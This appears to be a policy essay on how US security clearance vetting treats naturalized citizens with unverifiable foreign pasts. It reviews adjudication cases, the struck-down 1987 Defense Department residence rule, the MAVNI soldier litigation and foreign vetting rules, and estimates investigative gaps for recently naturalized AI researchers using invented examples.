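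More investigation can fill a gap in an applicant's past, but it can't remove the foreign influence concern raised by a mother who lives in Baghdad. It may even make that concern worse by turning up cousins whom the applicant forgot to list. After he has spent ten years in the United States, most of the checks no longer cover his unconfirmed years abroad, but his mother is still in Baghdad. The most he can do is build a life in the United States that outweighs the connection.

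The Oxford graduates have a large gap but probably few worrying ties, since Britain is a close ally. But Henderson warns that a long stay abroad can still raise concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities, which include work for a foreign organization. A graduate who still does paid research for a British institute would have to explain that job even if Americans could vouch for his years in Oxford.

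### What decided three recent cases

The Defense Department publishes its administrative judges' decisions about contractors' employees, with the names removed. Three decisions from 2024 to 2026 concern naturalized citizens whose early lives would have been very hard to check. All three applicants lost, but the judges did not base any of these results on facts that nobody could verify.

The translator in Harvey's 2026 case was born in Iraq, came to the United States as a refugee in 2008 and became a citizen in 2016. He wanted to work for a contractor in Iraq. He testified that he had worked with the Kurdish government, that a friend had been murdered and that terrorists had bombed his shop. Harvey cites no other evidence for these events, but didn't count the lack of confirmation against the translator.

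The translator had also lived in Canada from 2018 to 2023, so he had spent about three of the five years before his application outside the United States. The government did not complain about coverage of that time. The investigator's summary lists a 2022 drunk-driving arrest in Canada as "developed", which suggests that investigators found it without his help.

Harvey refused the clearance for three other reasons. The man's parents, brother, two sisters and three cousins lived in Iraq, where terrorists could threaten them to pressure him, and he phoned his mother three or four times a week. He had made no payments on 19 debts totaling $109,131. He had also answered "no" to two questions about debts on his form, and explained at the hearing that he was "taking a shortcut". The charge of foreign preference failed. He had renewed his Iraqi passport after becoming an American, but Harvey accepted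 that he wanted it for safety when visiting his family.

*ISCR Case No. 23-01334* (Harvey, 2024) was decided solely on the applicant's relatives and property. As a boy in Lebanon, he had seen a terrorist murder his father. He moved to the United States at 16 and became a citizen in 2014. Later that year he moved to another country in Southwest Asia, where he still lived when the case was decided. Under the six-month test, his case looks far worse than those of the Oxford graduates, because he had spent all of the previous five years abroad. But he had worked for a large American defense contractor at a compound where most people were US citizens, and the government raised only foreign influence as a concern.

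The applicant had stayed in Lebanon 22 times in seven years. His mother, brother and sister lived in an area under the control of a major terrorist organization, and he and his wife owned property in the country worth about $145,000. He had worked under an interim clearance, and he lost his job when he did not receive a full clearance. Harvey wrote that the refusal was not a judgment on the applicant's loyalty or patriotism.

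The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 23-00576* (Wesley, 2024) took his first degree in Iraq and earned a master's and a doctorate at a Ukrainian university before settling in the United States at 45. His degrees could well have been hard to confirm by the time he applied in February 2022, but the government's allegations didn't mention them. The allegations concerned his current contacts in Iraq, Ukraine, Kenya and Indonesia, and his failure to list foreign contacts, including his three children in Iraq, on his form.

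Wesley found that the man had mitigated the concern about his omissions, which he had blamed on misunderstanding the questions. He was denied a clearance because of his foreign contacts. He spoke to his mother in Iraq every day, and his daughter and two sisters worked for the Iraqi government. Over the years he had also sent $9,000 to $10,000 to women abroad, several of whom he had met on dating sites. Wesley thought it impossible to predict whether the man would stop looking for such relationships. A complete record of his student years in Ukraine would not have removed that uncertainty, because it concerned his future conduct.

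All three men represented themselves, and none submitted any documents. Documents could not have changed the fact that the translator's parents lived in Iraq, but a repayment plan for even one or two of his smaller debts would have helped with the financial charge. An applicant who bears the burden of proof and offers only his own testimony has a poor chance on any subject, including years abroad that no investigator could check.

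A case reaches a judge only after the government has alleged something under the guidelines and the applicant has contested it. The published decisions therefore leave out applicants whose files contained too little information or whose employers gave up waiting, so they don't show that missing information rarely prevents a clearance. They do show that the government will pursue an applicant's present ties even when the distant past might have offered an easier reason to hesitate.

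They also give some comfort to applicants who make honest mistakes about their lives abroad. The translator had left his Canadian arrest off the form, although the question covered incidents "in the U.S. or abroad". Harvey believed him when he said he had thought it was only about the United States. Harvey did not excuse the translator for leaving out his debts, which he knew about and chose not to list.

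## Whether a fixed period of US residence should replace the missing checks

In 1987 the Defense Department introduced a waiting period to deal with applicants whose pasts it could not check. Naturalized citizens from certain countries could not get a clearance until they had been citizens for five years or had lived in the United States for ten. A federal judge blocked the rule a year later, but several American agencies and allied governments now ask all applicants for some years of residence, wherever they were born.

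### The 1987 rule

The rule grew out of a spy scandal in 1985, when the FBI arrested three retired members of the US Navy and one who was still serving, all of them born in the United States. The Secretary of Defense responded by appointing the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, led by a retired general, Richard Stilwell. The commission reported in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) that the department could at the time clear naturalized citizens at any level, whatever country they came from, and required no US residence beyond the five years that people typically needed to become citizens.

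The commission knew of "relatively few cases" in which hostile agents had got in this way, but it thought the policy undoubtedly increased the risk. It recommended that new citizens who came from adversary countries or kept their old citizenship should ordinarily have to live in the United States for five years after naturalizing before getting a clearance. The text of the recommendation is garbled, but it seems to have allowed an exception for people with ten years of history that investigators could check.

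The department changed this in the rule that took effect on January 2, 1987. It replaced ten years of investigative coverage with ten years of US residence, so a refugee who had spent three easily checked years in France got no credit for them. It also dropped the requirement that new citizens spend their five years in the United States. A man who naturalized in 1981 and then went back to Hanoi for five years would have qualified under the rule's wording.

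The department listed 29 countries and areas with interests adverse to the United States. The rule covered naturalized citizens who came from a listed country or had lived in one for a significant part of their lives. The department also secretly applied the rule to people from China, which wasn't on the list. Native-born Americans were exempt however long they had lived in a listed country.

New citizens who fell short of the residence requirement could ask for limited access if there was a "compelling need" for them. They had to take a polygraph, and they still could not see Top Secret material or anything the government would not release to their country of origin. For someone from Vietnam, that presumably ruled out almost all classified material.

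### Huynh v. Carlucci

Phong and Vien Huynh, a brother and sister, escaped from Vietnam in 1978, reached the United States in 1979 and became citizens in 1985. Both worked at a Navy weapons research center in Dahlgren, Virginia, Phong as an electrical engineer and Vien as a computer scientist. According to federal judge Thomas Hogan's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of February 1988, a supervisor told them on Vien's first day that, under the rule, Phong might lose his job and Vien might never get a clearance. Their employer advised both to look for other work.

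Seven weeks later the center moved Vien to its public works department, where she could do computer work that needed no clearance. Phong, who had already held an interim Secret clearance, had his promotion delayed. They applied for limited access, heard nothing, and sued the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, in December 1987.

The department then became much more accommodating. It found Phong eligible for a final clearance, saying the rule did not apply to applications already pending, but internal Navy memos said the opposite. The department also decided that it was "critical" to consider Vien for limited access, although she was a recent graduate with no experience in her field. Hogan thought these changes gave the Huynhs no assurance about the future, and he let the case continue.

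The department defended the rule by arguing that investigators typically couldn't get background information on people born in the listed countries, and that what they did get was harder to verify than information from elsewhere. Without accurate information, adjudicators couldn't decide whether a clearance was clearly consistent with the national interest.

Hogan held that the rule classified citizens by national origin. Courts allow this only under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is necessary for a compelling interest and precisely tailored to it. The department argued that it was discriminating only temporarily and only against some naturalized citizens, but Hogan found no authority for treating temporary discrimination more leniently. He added that on the evidence so far he was "hard put to find even a rational basis" for the rule.

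The department's counterintelligence chief said he knew every case of espionage against the United States and its allies since 1966, yet he could name only one spy in those 22 years whom the rule would have stopped. In the previous three years, citizens whom the rule did not cover had been involved in at least 23 incidents of spying.

By these numbers, the rule would have prevented very little spying. That doesn't mean recently naturalized citizens were safer than other people, because far fewer of them held clearances. About 3.8 million people had Defense Department clearances in 1985. If each incident involved a different cleared person, 23 incidents in three years is about one a year for every 500,000 people. The rule's target group had one spy in 22 years, which would be a higher rate if the group averaged fewer than about 22,500 cleared people, as it may well have, though a rate based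 on a single spy is close to guesswork.

Hogan also doubted the list of countries, which officially left out China and Lebanon and did not account for allies that had recently spied on the United States. The list also fit the department's argument poorly, because the argument was about records but countries were listed for hostility. Hostile governments tend to refuse American requests, but records could be just as hard to get from a friendly country whose archives had burned.

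Hogan granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects plaintiffs who are likely to win while the court decides the case. It required the department to review the Huynhs individually, as it reviewed other citizens, but didn't give them clearances. The department could still consider a lack of verifiable background, pressure from the former country and that country's hostility. Hogan therefore accepted that a past nobody can check may count against an applicant, but he objected to a rule that made it decisive for some citizens without reviewing them individually.

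The court declared the rule unconstitutional on March 14, 1991. By then both Huynhs had been in the country for more than ten years and would have satisfied the rule. In a settlement that December, the department agreed to publicize the decision, to let people harmed by the rule file discrimination charges, and not to object that the charges were late. These terms appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Order to Show Cause Why Motion to Dismiss Should Not Be Granted* (1994), which refers to the rule as "formerly codified". In its later clearance orders, from 1995 and 2017, the government disclaims discrimination by national origin.

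The 1994 order concerns Wartan Bozoghlanian, an engineering applicant of Lebanese origin, and suggests how such a rule can be applied more broadly than it was written. He alleged that a recruiter for the defense contractor Raytheon told him in 1987 that he needed to have been a citizen for five to ten years. Raytheon denied interviewing him. If the recruiter did say this, he was wrong, because Bozoghlanian had been a permanent resident since 1977 and already had the ten years of residence.

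### Whether anyone can check the past

The case for a waiting period depends on all four of these claims being true: some applicants' pasts can't be checked, those applicants are riskier, years in the United States supply the missing evidence, and reviewing people individually doesn't work as well. If individual review works just as well, for instance, there is no reason to make anyone wait.

An applicant's birthplace is a poor guide to how much of their life can't be checked. Some pasts clearly can't be, and investigators in 1987 weren't able to call a police station in Saigon. But Vien Huynh had just finished college and had lived in the United States for eight years, so she was probably a teenager when she left Vietnam. Investigators could very likely have covered her whole adult life without any overseas leads.

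Under the same regulations, the department could also look for people in the United States who had known an applicant overseas. Hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese refugees had arrived since 1975, so investigators would have had somebody to ask about many applicants.

### Whether people with unchecked pasts are riskier

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares spies with other cleared people by how much investigators had confirmed about their pasts. The available data cover birthplace and foreign ties instead.

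The main source is a series of studies by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security. According to the abstract of its 2008 study, Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized and to have foreign attachments, and so to act from divided loyalties. Even so, 65 percent of the post-1990 spies were native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* reports that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in about half of the cases since 1990, compared with fewer than one in five before.

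If the other 35 percent were naturalized, that is nearly six times naturalized citizens' share of all US citizens, which was about 6 percent in 2008. The figure is rough because the group was only a few dozen people. The fair comparison would be with naturalized citizens' share of clearance holders, but nobody appears to have published that number.

In a larger count, the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank that favors immigration, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born. A related Cato article puts the yearly chance of being an identified spy at about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents and 1 in 13.1 million for the native-born, so the foreign-born rate was again about six times as high. But the count includes commercial spying and people who never became citizens, many of whom could not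 have applied for a clearance.

Foreign-born people are therefore overrepresented among known spies. The most likely reason, given in the 2008 abstract, is that some have current loyalties or ties to another country. Those ties can be just as strong in someone whose early life is fully documented. The figures are a reason to examine foreign influence closely, but they provide very little evidence about missing records.

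Very few people born in China become spies. The Cato Institute puts the yearly chance at about 1 in 404,000. Of the 276 people it identified as spying for China, 62 percent were born there and 24 percent in the United States, so a rule aimed at people born in China would have missed more than a third.

By a rough calculation, a three-year waiting period would delay about 28,000 recently naturalized applicants for each spy it stopped, even if every would-be spy gave up instead of waiting. This assumes the mid-1980s rate of one incident a year for every 500,000 cleared people, and that recently naturalized applicants are six times as risky, which gives about one spy a year for every 83,000 of them. One spy can do enormous damage, so the ratio alone doesn't settle the question, but an agency would want to know what else it could do with those applicants in that time.

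PERSEREC's 2017 study covers 209 Americans involved in espionage-related crimes from 1947 to 2015. Researchers could not find the education level of 27 of the 67 people whose crimes began since 1990. Thirteen of those 27 were naturalized citizens, and the study suggests that foreign schooling may have been hard to trace. Basic facts about a life abroad can stay missing even after a criminal case and a search of government files. But the study can't show whether these facts were missing more often for offenders than for innocent people with similar backgrounds.

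### Whether years in the United States supply the evidence

The argument for waiting is strongest for routine checks, most of which cover a set number of years before the application, so each year in the United States replaces a year abroad. Ten years was not an arbitrary number, because the longest of the 1997 periods, for police records, is ten years. After ten years of residence, an applicant has American police files, employers and friends for every check with a fixed period.

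Residence may help ease concerns about foreign influence too, because the American relationships and loyalties that adjudicators can count in an applicant's favor take time to build. But it doesn't reduce the concern about a parent who still lives in Baghdad.

A period of US residence gives investigators no new information about an applicant's earlier years abroad. If an intelligence service recruited someone at twenty and told him to live quietly, it would only have to wait for the period to end. Supporters of stricter vetting often cite Manuel Rocha, a US ambassador who secretly worked for Cuba. *The Rocha Spy Case*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, reports that he was born in Colombia and naturalized in his late twenties, and that Cuba appears to have recruited him before he naturalized. His case is weak support for a waiting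 period, though, because he had come to New York as a child and had lived in the United States for about twenty years by the time he joined the State Department in 1981.

Other spies began long after any plausible waiting period would have ended. John Joungwoong Yai became a citizen in 1981 and ran small businesses in Los Angeles. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI arrested him in 2003 for working for North Korea. He had no clearance, though he had tried to get a government job with access to secrets. In PERSEREC's data, 51 percent of those who began spying since 1990 were 40 or older when they started, compared with 24 percent in the 1980s. Only 18 percent began outside the United States, and 59 percent volunteered.

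In the report that proposed the waiting period, the 1985 commission also wrote that the "greater and more probable threat" was a person recruited after being cleared, and complained that the department put little effort into reinvestigating people who already held clearances. Continuous vetting now does some of that reinvestigation, and it covers both native-born and naturalized employees.

A period of US residence also produces evidence only if investigators collect it. A Secret investigation doesn't require interviews with neighbors or references, so an applicant's ten years of good conduct in Ohio might appear in the file only as the lack of a police record and a good credit score. Two interviews with people who knew the applicant abroad could be more informative, and they would take weeks instead of years.

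### Whether individual review can do as well

In 1985 there were good reasons to distrust individual review. The commission found that the Defense Department gave its adjudicators no formal training and that two adjudicators could reach different results on the same facts. In 1984 adjudicators denied only 2.5 percent of initial clearances within the department and 0.2 percent for contractors. Someone who believed adjudicators would approve nearly anyone could reasonably want a rule that took the decision away from them.

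The department had nevertheless reviewed naturalized citizens individually for decades, and could name only one spy whom a waiting period would have stopped. In more recent decisions, adjudicators have also distinguished between applicants whom a fixed rule would treat alike. Gales (2004), in *ISCR Case No. 02-26961*, granted a clearance to a 28-year-old engineer born in Vietnam who had become a citizen in March 2001, a little over three years earlier. Gales found that none of his relatives abroad were Vietnamese agents or in a position where the Vietnamese government could exploit them. Noel (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 18-02523*, denied a clearance to a naturalized citizen from China who had not mitigated the concerns about her family. Both judges were assessing present ties, and the length of each applicant's residence would not have shown whose relatives were the greater concern.

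Neither decision proves that individual review catches spies, because an adjudicator who approves an unknown agent learns of the mistake only if the agent is later arrested. The claim that a fixed period of residence would do better is hard to test for the same reason, and the single case from 1966 to 1987 comes closest to testing it.

The strongest argument for a fixed rule is that applicants can know the requirement in advance. An applicant who needs ten years of residence can plan for it, and if the rule is unlawful she can challenge it, as the Huynhs did. An individual refusal is far harder to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is "Prohibited"* (2012) describes the case of Mahmoud Hegab, a budget analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who alleged that the agency had revoked his clearance because of his wife's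 religion, her speech and her job with an Islamic organization. A federal judge held that the court could not review the revocation even if the agency had acted from prejudice.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* points out that this ruling is hard to reconcile with *Webster v. Doe*, in which the Supreme Court let a CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his firing. An agency with a written ban on recent immigrants from Vietnam would probably lose in court, while an adjudicator who applied the same ban without stating it might never have to explain the decision. This is a serious weakness in individual review, but written reasons and a real appeal would address it without imposing a fixed period of residence on everyone.

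Individual review can also involve a waiting period. Under the deviation rule, someone with several unconfirmed years abroad may have to wait more than four years before the recent gap is short enough. Witnesses can shorten this wait, unlike the one under the 1987 rule.

### The 2019 ruling for naturalized soldiers

The Defense Department returned to group rules in 2016. Since 2009, the Army had recruited non-citizens with medical training or scarce language skills through the Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) program. Recruits could become citizens soon after joining, so many naturalized without the usual five years of residence. The Army enlisted 10,892 people through MAVNI.

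A department memo of September 2016 barred them from clearances until they had finished their first enlistment, even if they had become citizens. This was in effect a waiting period. The department dropped it in June 2017, after soldiers had sued, but the delay had already harmed some soldiers' careers. Sergeant Valdeta Mehanja, a flight instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the air, became too old for officer training before she could get the clearance she needed to become an Army pilot. Sergeant Sandeep Singh passed the 21-day selection course for the Special Forces but couldn't attend the next stage without a clearance.

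The memo also required MAVNI soldiers to undergo a search of nine intelligence, security and law enforcement databases every two years for as long as they had any connection with the department. The requirement applied even to a former soldier who drove a truck for Boeing and saw nothing classified. Seventeen naturalized soldiers challenged the searches, and Judge Thomas Zilly of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for them in *Tiwari et al v. Mattis* in January 2019.

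The department argued that it was sorting soldiers by how they had enlisted, not by where they were born. Zilly answered that everyone in the program had by definition been born abroad, and he followed Hogan in applying strict scrutiny. He accepted that national security could be a compelling interest. The department cited classified reports of hostile governments placing agents in the program or recruiting soldiers already in it. Zilly chose not to read them because he thought the searches failed strict scrutiny even if the reports were right.

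His reasons were mostly about evidence. The soldiers had already been through a full Top Secret investigation, a database search and a counterintelligence review to enlist. The department offered no evidence that repeating the database search every two years would find what those checks had missed. It compared a 13 percent failure rate among MAVNI soldiers with a 1 percent clearance denial rate among others. But the 13 percent included findings that people were unfit for service as well as clearance decisions, and the department's witness could not separate the two.

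The department's witnesses also conceded that no MAVNI soldier who became a citizen had ever been charged with espionage or any other crime. The soldiers' lawyers estimated that more than 5,000 had naturalized. Even with no cases among 5,000 people, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be alarming. ClearanceJobs reports that one of the roughly 10,000 recruits had been charged with espionage-related activity. The charged recruit discussed at the trial, Chaoqun Ji, was a Chinese citizen who never reached basic training. A jury later convicted him of acting as a Chinese agent.

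Zilly's best point is that the policy left out some people who had lived abroad. It did not require repeated searches for people who were US citizens from birth but had never been to the country before enlisting, or for citizens of Micronesia or Palau, who may serve without becoming US citizens. If the department was worried about lives spent abroad, the policy should have covered these groups too.

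Zilly's narrow ruling forbade the routine searches on the seventeen plaintiffs unless the department had a reason to suspect the individual soldier, though he expected it to benefit other soldiers who had enlisted between February 2012 and September 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) told Congress that it strongly disagreed but would not appeal, because the decision struck down only one part of the monitoring and left the government other ways to address its concerns. ClearanceJobs reports that the Pentagon soon began giving MAVNI soldiers written reasons and a right of appeal instead of just labeling them unsuitable.

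Because all seventeen had already undergone unusually thorough investigations, the case doesn't settle what an agency may do about a citizen whose past it has tried and failed to check. Hogan and Zilly were both trial judges, so their rulings do not bind other courts. But they agree that an agency may investigate a citizen more closely for a reason particular to that person, and that foreign birth is not such a reason.

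### Rules that ask everyone for residence

Zilly also relied on *Faruki v. Rogers*, a 1972 case about a law that required Foreign Service officers to have been citizens for at least ten years. The law named no countries, but a three-judge court struck it down because it burdened only naturalized citizens. The judges noted that an American born abroad who had never lived in the United States could take the entrance examination at once.

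A rule based only on where people have lived avoids this problem. It treats a diplomat's native-born son and a refugee the same way, so a court would probably ask only whether it had a rational basis, and the difficulty of checking years abroad provides one. It also comes closer to addressing the real problem, which is the gaps in what investigators can check.

Several US agencies require a fixed period of US residence for hiring. Customs and Border Protection requires applicants to have lived in the United States for at least three of the last five years. It can make an exception for people who were abroad working for the government or serving in the military, their dependents, contractors and volunteers who supported the government, and students on programs sponsored by American colleges. The Federal Bureau of Prisons also requires three of the last five years, but counts federal or military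 service overseas, including time spent there as a dependent. An agency still has to investigate applicants who meet its residence requirement.

The exceptions make sense as a way of predicting coverage, since an Army sergeant in Germany, for example, has American supervisors and an American personnel file. But the exceptions leave out many people whom investigators could check fairly easily. If two students shared a house in Oxford, the one who came for a year through a college in Vermont may qualify for an exception, while the one who enrolled directly at Oxford may not.

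In Britain, applicants normally need five years' UK residence for a Security Check, which allows regular access to secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which covers top secret material. Under government guidance, lacking this residence does not necessarily rule an applicant out. The Foreign Office has required only two of the last ten years, including one unbroken year. It has also considered people who fell short because they were abroad studying, living with their parents or serving the government, if they could give referees for those years.

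Australia deals most directly with pasts that can't be checked. Its vetting agency requires applicants to be citizens with a "checkable background", meaning it can verify their lives from reliable sources over five years for the lowest clearance, Baseline, and ten for the next two, Negative Vetting 1 and 2. Time abroad counts if the agency can confirm it. If it can't, the organization that wants to employ the person may ask for a waiver by showing an exceptional business need and accepting the risk. The waiver applies only to that job, lasts for a limited time and comes up for review.

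Canada also bases its screening on a period of verifiable history, generally five years for its basic reliability status and ten for Secret and Top Secret. Applicants who have lived outside Canada during that period may have to supply foreign police certificates and references. If officials still can't verify enough of that history, they may be unable to complete the screening.

| Rule | Years | What happens to years abroad |
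|---|---|---|
| US Customs and Border Protection | 3 of the last 5 in the US | Excused for listed reasons, mostly links to the US government |
| US Federal Bureau of Prisons | 3 of the last 5 in the US | Count if spent in federal or military service, or as a dependent |
| Britain, Security Check | Normally 5 in the UK | Officials may make exceptions |
| Britain, Developed Vetting | Normally 10 in the UK | Officials may make exceptions |
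| Australia, Baseline | 5 that officials can check | Count if verified; otherwise a waiver for one job |
| Australia, Negative Vetting 1 and 2 | 10 that officials can check | The same |
| Canada, Secret and Top Secret | Generally 10 that officials can verify | Count if verified |

The two invented applicants, Lena and Mark, show how differently these rules work. Lena arrived in January 2019 and became a citizen in 2024. Mark, a citizen from birth, came home in December 2023. Both apply in December 2026, and Mark's file is missing far more.

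If the foreign city where Lena and Mark both lived had been in a listed country, the 1987 rule would have made Lena wait until January 2029 and let Mark apply at once, although their coverage would justify the reverse. Both pass the three-in-five rule, Mark by about two weeks. The British residence periods would at least put the two in the right order. With the same histories in Britain, Lena would have enough residence for a Security Check and be about two years short for Developed Vetting, while Mark would be two years short for the first and seven for the second.

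A rule requiring three years of US residence in the past five would mostly block Americans who have recently come home. Naturalized citizens have usually lived in the United States for five years before they can apply for a clearance, so nearly all of them meet the requirement on the day they take the oath. The rule could also block people who naturalize faster, as the MAVNI soldiers did and as some people propose for AI researchers.

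A pure residence rule also ignores good evidence. Mark has a former colleague in Denver and a former flatmate in Texas who between them can describe three of his last four years abroad. A British official could consider their accounts only by making an exception. Under the Australian approach, their accounts would help determine whether he met the requirement, which depends on how much of his life officials can verify. The 1985 commission seems to have intended something close to this with its ten years of investigative coverage, which the Defense Department later changed to ten years of residence.

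## How large the gaps are for recently naturalized AI researchers

Many AI researchers have lived in the United States for more than ten years before they become citizens, because they came as students and then waited years for permanent residence. Investigators may therefore find it easier to check the past of someone who became a citizen last month than that of a native-born American who has just come home from a job in London.

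### How many AI researchers came from abroad

The best overall estimate, now more than three years old, is that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* attributes this finding to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The figure includes people with very different backgrounds, such as a man from Boston who earned his degree in Toronto and a woman whose parents brought her from Shanghai when she was three.

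Newer figures cover much smaller groups. In June 2025 Meta named the first 11 researchers in its Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. They had not necessarily just arrived. Shengjia Zhao, who became the lab's chief scientist, studied in Beijing and then earned a doctorate at Stanford.

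Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Her remarks come from a Washington Post article that Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes at length. The article doesn't explain how she made either estimate.

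Fewer researchers may now be coming from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found signs, in limited data, that talented Chinese researchers were increasingly choosing to stay in China. If this continues, the Chinese-born researchers who naturalize over the next few years will increasingly be people who arrived long ago, so investigators will be able to check more of their lives easily.

Just Security cites a finding that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. But newer figures cited by Sternstein indicate that 68 percent of the China-educated authors at the NeurIPS conference were still in China in 2025. If so, the 72 percent figure can't be true of the field as a whole, and it probably describes an earlier year or a more select group.

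None of these sources counts naturalized citizens, who matter most here because non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information. About 51 percent of all foreign-born residents were naturalized citizens in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Naturalization* (2025). If the same share of the 70 percent in CSET's estimate were naturalized, they would make up a little over a third of leading AI researchers. The real figure is probably lower, because the 70 percent includes some native-born Americans and many researchers are young people on student or work visas.

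Surveys of graduates don't show how many AI researchers have become citizens either. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reports that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programs in the United States said they planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship, but the figure combines the two plans and doesn't show how many graduates carried them out. Just Security says company-level figures are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many naturalized citizens work at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other lab.

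### Why a new citizen may have arrived long ago

Foreign-born AI workers often enter the United States as students, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the country to admit more skilled immigrants. Neufeld (2026) told Congress that American universities are the "front door" for foreign talent and that work visas and green cards mainly help to keep people who are already in the country. Over 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top American AI startups first came on student visas, though founders aren't a random sample of researchers. A researcher with an American doctorate must also have spent several years in the country.

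Time on a student visa doesn't count toward the residence needed for citizenship. According to the Congressional Research Service, an immigrant must normally live in the United States as a permanent resident for five years, or for three if married to a citizen for at least that long. The government then processes the application, which took a median of 5.5 months in the first nine months of fiscal year 2025.

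Even a very lucky foreign student, who finishes her doctorate in five years and gets a green card on the day she graduates, will therefore have lived in the United States for almost ten and a half years when she becomes a citizen. That is longer than the ten years covered by the police check, the longest of the fixed periods. Most graduates wait longer because they first have to find an employer and get through the queue for green cards. IFP rightly criticizes the growing queues, but each year a researcher spends waiting in the United States also gives investigators another year of US residence to check.

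Permanent residents who apply for naturalization after five years need to have been physically present in the United States for only 30 months of that time. Those who qualify through marriage need only 18 months. A researcher who often spent two or three months at a time at a laboratory in Zurich could meet the requirement and still have recently spent a good deal of time abroad.

In August 2025 the immigration agency announced that it would resume "neighborhood investigations" of applicants for citizenship, in which it may ask for letters from neighbors, employers and coworkers. These letters could later lead a clearance investigator to useful witnesses, though mostly to people who knew the applicant in the United States.

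### Three researchers in December 2026

The following three invented researchers are all in their thirties, so the shorter periods for young applicants don't apply to them. They all apply for a Top Secret clearance at the start of December 2026.

Elif moved from Ankara to Illinois in August 2014 to do a doctorate. She finished in 2019, joined an AI company in San Francisco and got her green card in March 2021. She became a citizen in September 2026, after the usual five years and a few months of processing.

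Mateusz earned his doctorate in Warsaw and worked there until an American company hired him. He arrived in June 2021 with a green card and became a citizen in mid-November 2026, which is about as fast as the ordinary rules allow someone to move from a foreign job to citizenship. Many people hired from abroad first spend time on a temporary work visa. If Mateusz had spent two years on one, he would have been in the country for seven and a half years when he became a citizen, instead of five and a half.

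The table also shows Mateusz's case under an imaginary law that lets AI researchers apply for citizenship after one year as permanent residents. In that version he doesn't arrive until June 2025, but he still becomes a citizen in November 2026.

Hannah was born in Minnesota and earned her doctorate in Seattle. She moved to London in December 2021 to work at an AI laboratory and came home in June 2026.

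The figures below are the years for which investigators would need sources from abroad, using the 1997 periods.

| Check | Elif, US doctorate | Mateusz, usual route | Mateusz, faster route | Hannah, back from London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Abroad | Abroad | Abroad | US |
| Most recent degree | US | Abroad | Abroad | US |
| Employment, 7 years | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| References, 7 years | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
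| Credit, 7 years | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Residences, 3 years | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Police records, 10 years | 0 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Total of the five checks, 34 years | 0 | 9 | 26.5 | 20.5 |
| Time abroad in the last 5 years | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Elif has been a citizen for less than three months, yet the only routine check that reaches abroad is the one on her birth.

Mateusz is harder to investigate on the usual route, but the years that need foreign sources all ended more than five years ago. His main difficulty may be verifying his doctorate. If the university in Warsaw never replied, the agency would probably need a deviation to clear him, as it would for Lena, whose only degree is also foreign.

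Hannah has been an American all her life, but she has spent the most time abroad in the last five years, more than even the version of Mateusz who naturalized quickly. The main test for a deviation covers those five years. A clearance rule that singled out recent citizens would not apply to her.

Hannah also has some advantages that the table leaves out. London has many AI researchers from the United States, and several of its laboratories belong to American companies. If she worked for one of these companies, its headquarters in California may have her personnel file, and a former supervisor may have transferred there. Either could keep her gap from being complete. Mateusz would have the same advantage if his job in Warsaw had been with an American company.

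### What faster citizenship would do

At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Mulligan called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign workers at American technology companies and described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset". OpenAI hires many foreigners and would benefit from such a policy, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. In its account of the event, the Post didn't report how many years she wanted to remove, or from which part of the process.

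The five checks with fixed periods cover a total of 34 years when their periods are added together. For an applicant who has moved to the United States only once and has lived there for R years, investigators need foreign sources for 31 − 4R of those years if R is between 3 and 7, and 34 − 5R if R is less than 3. Each year that a faster route to citizenship saves therefore adds four years to the amount that needs foreign sources, or five if the applicant has lived in the country for less than three years. For a researcher who arrives with a green card and takes the oath after three and a half years, which is already possible for some spouses of citizens, investigators need foreign sources for 17 of the 34 years, compared with 9 on the usual route.

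A faster route to citizenship would create far smaller gaps for people who had studied in the United States than for people hired directly from foreign laboratories and naturalized after one year. Suppose Congress gave foreign students a green card and citizenship soon after they finished their doctorates. Someone who arrived from Ankara, took five years to finish her doctorate and naturalized six months later would have lived in the country for five and a half years, as long as Mateusz on the usual route, and her degree would be American. Investigators would have to check more years abroad for her than for Elif, but they could still easily confirm nearly all of her recent life.

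Some noncitizens can already naturalize quickly, including those serving in the armed forces, such as the MAVNI soldiers. Immigration law also allows up to five people a year to naturalize after one year of residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. Neither route was designed for large numbers of AI researchers.

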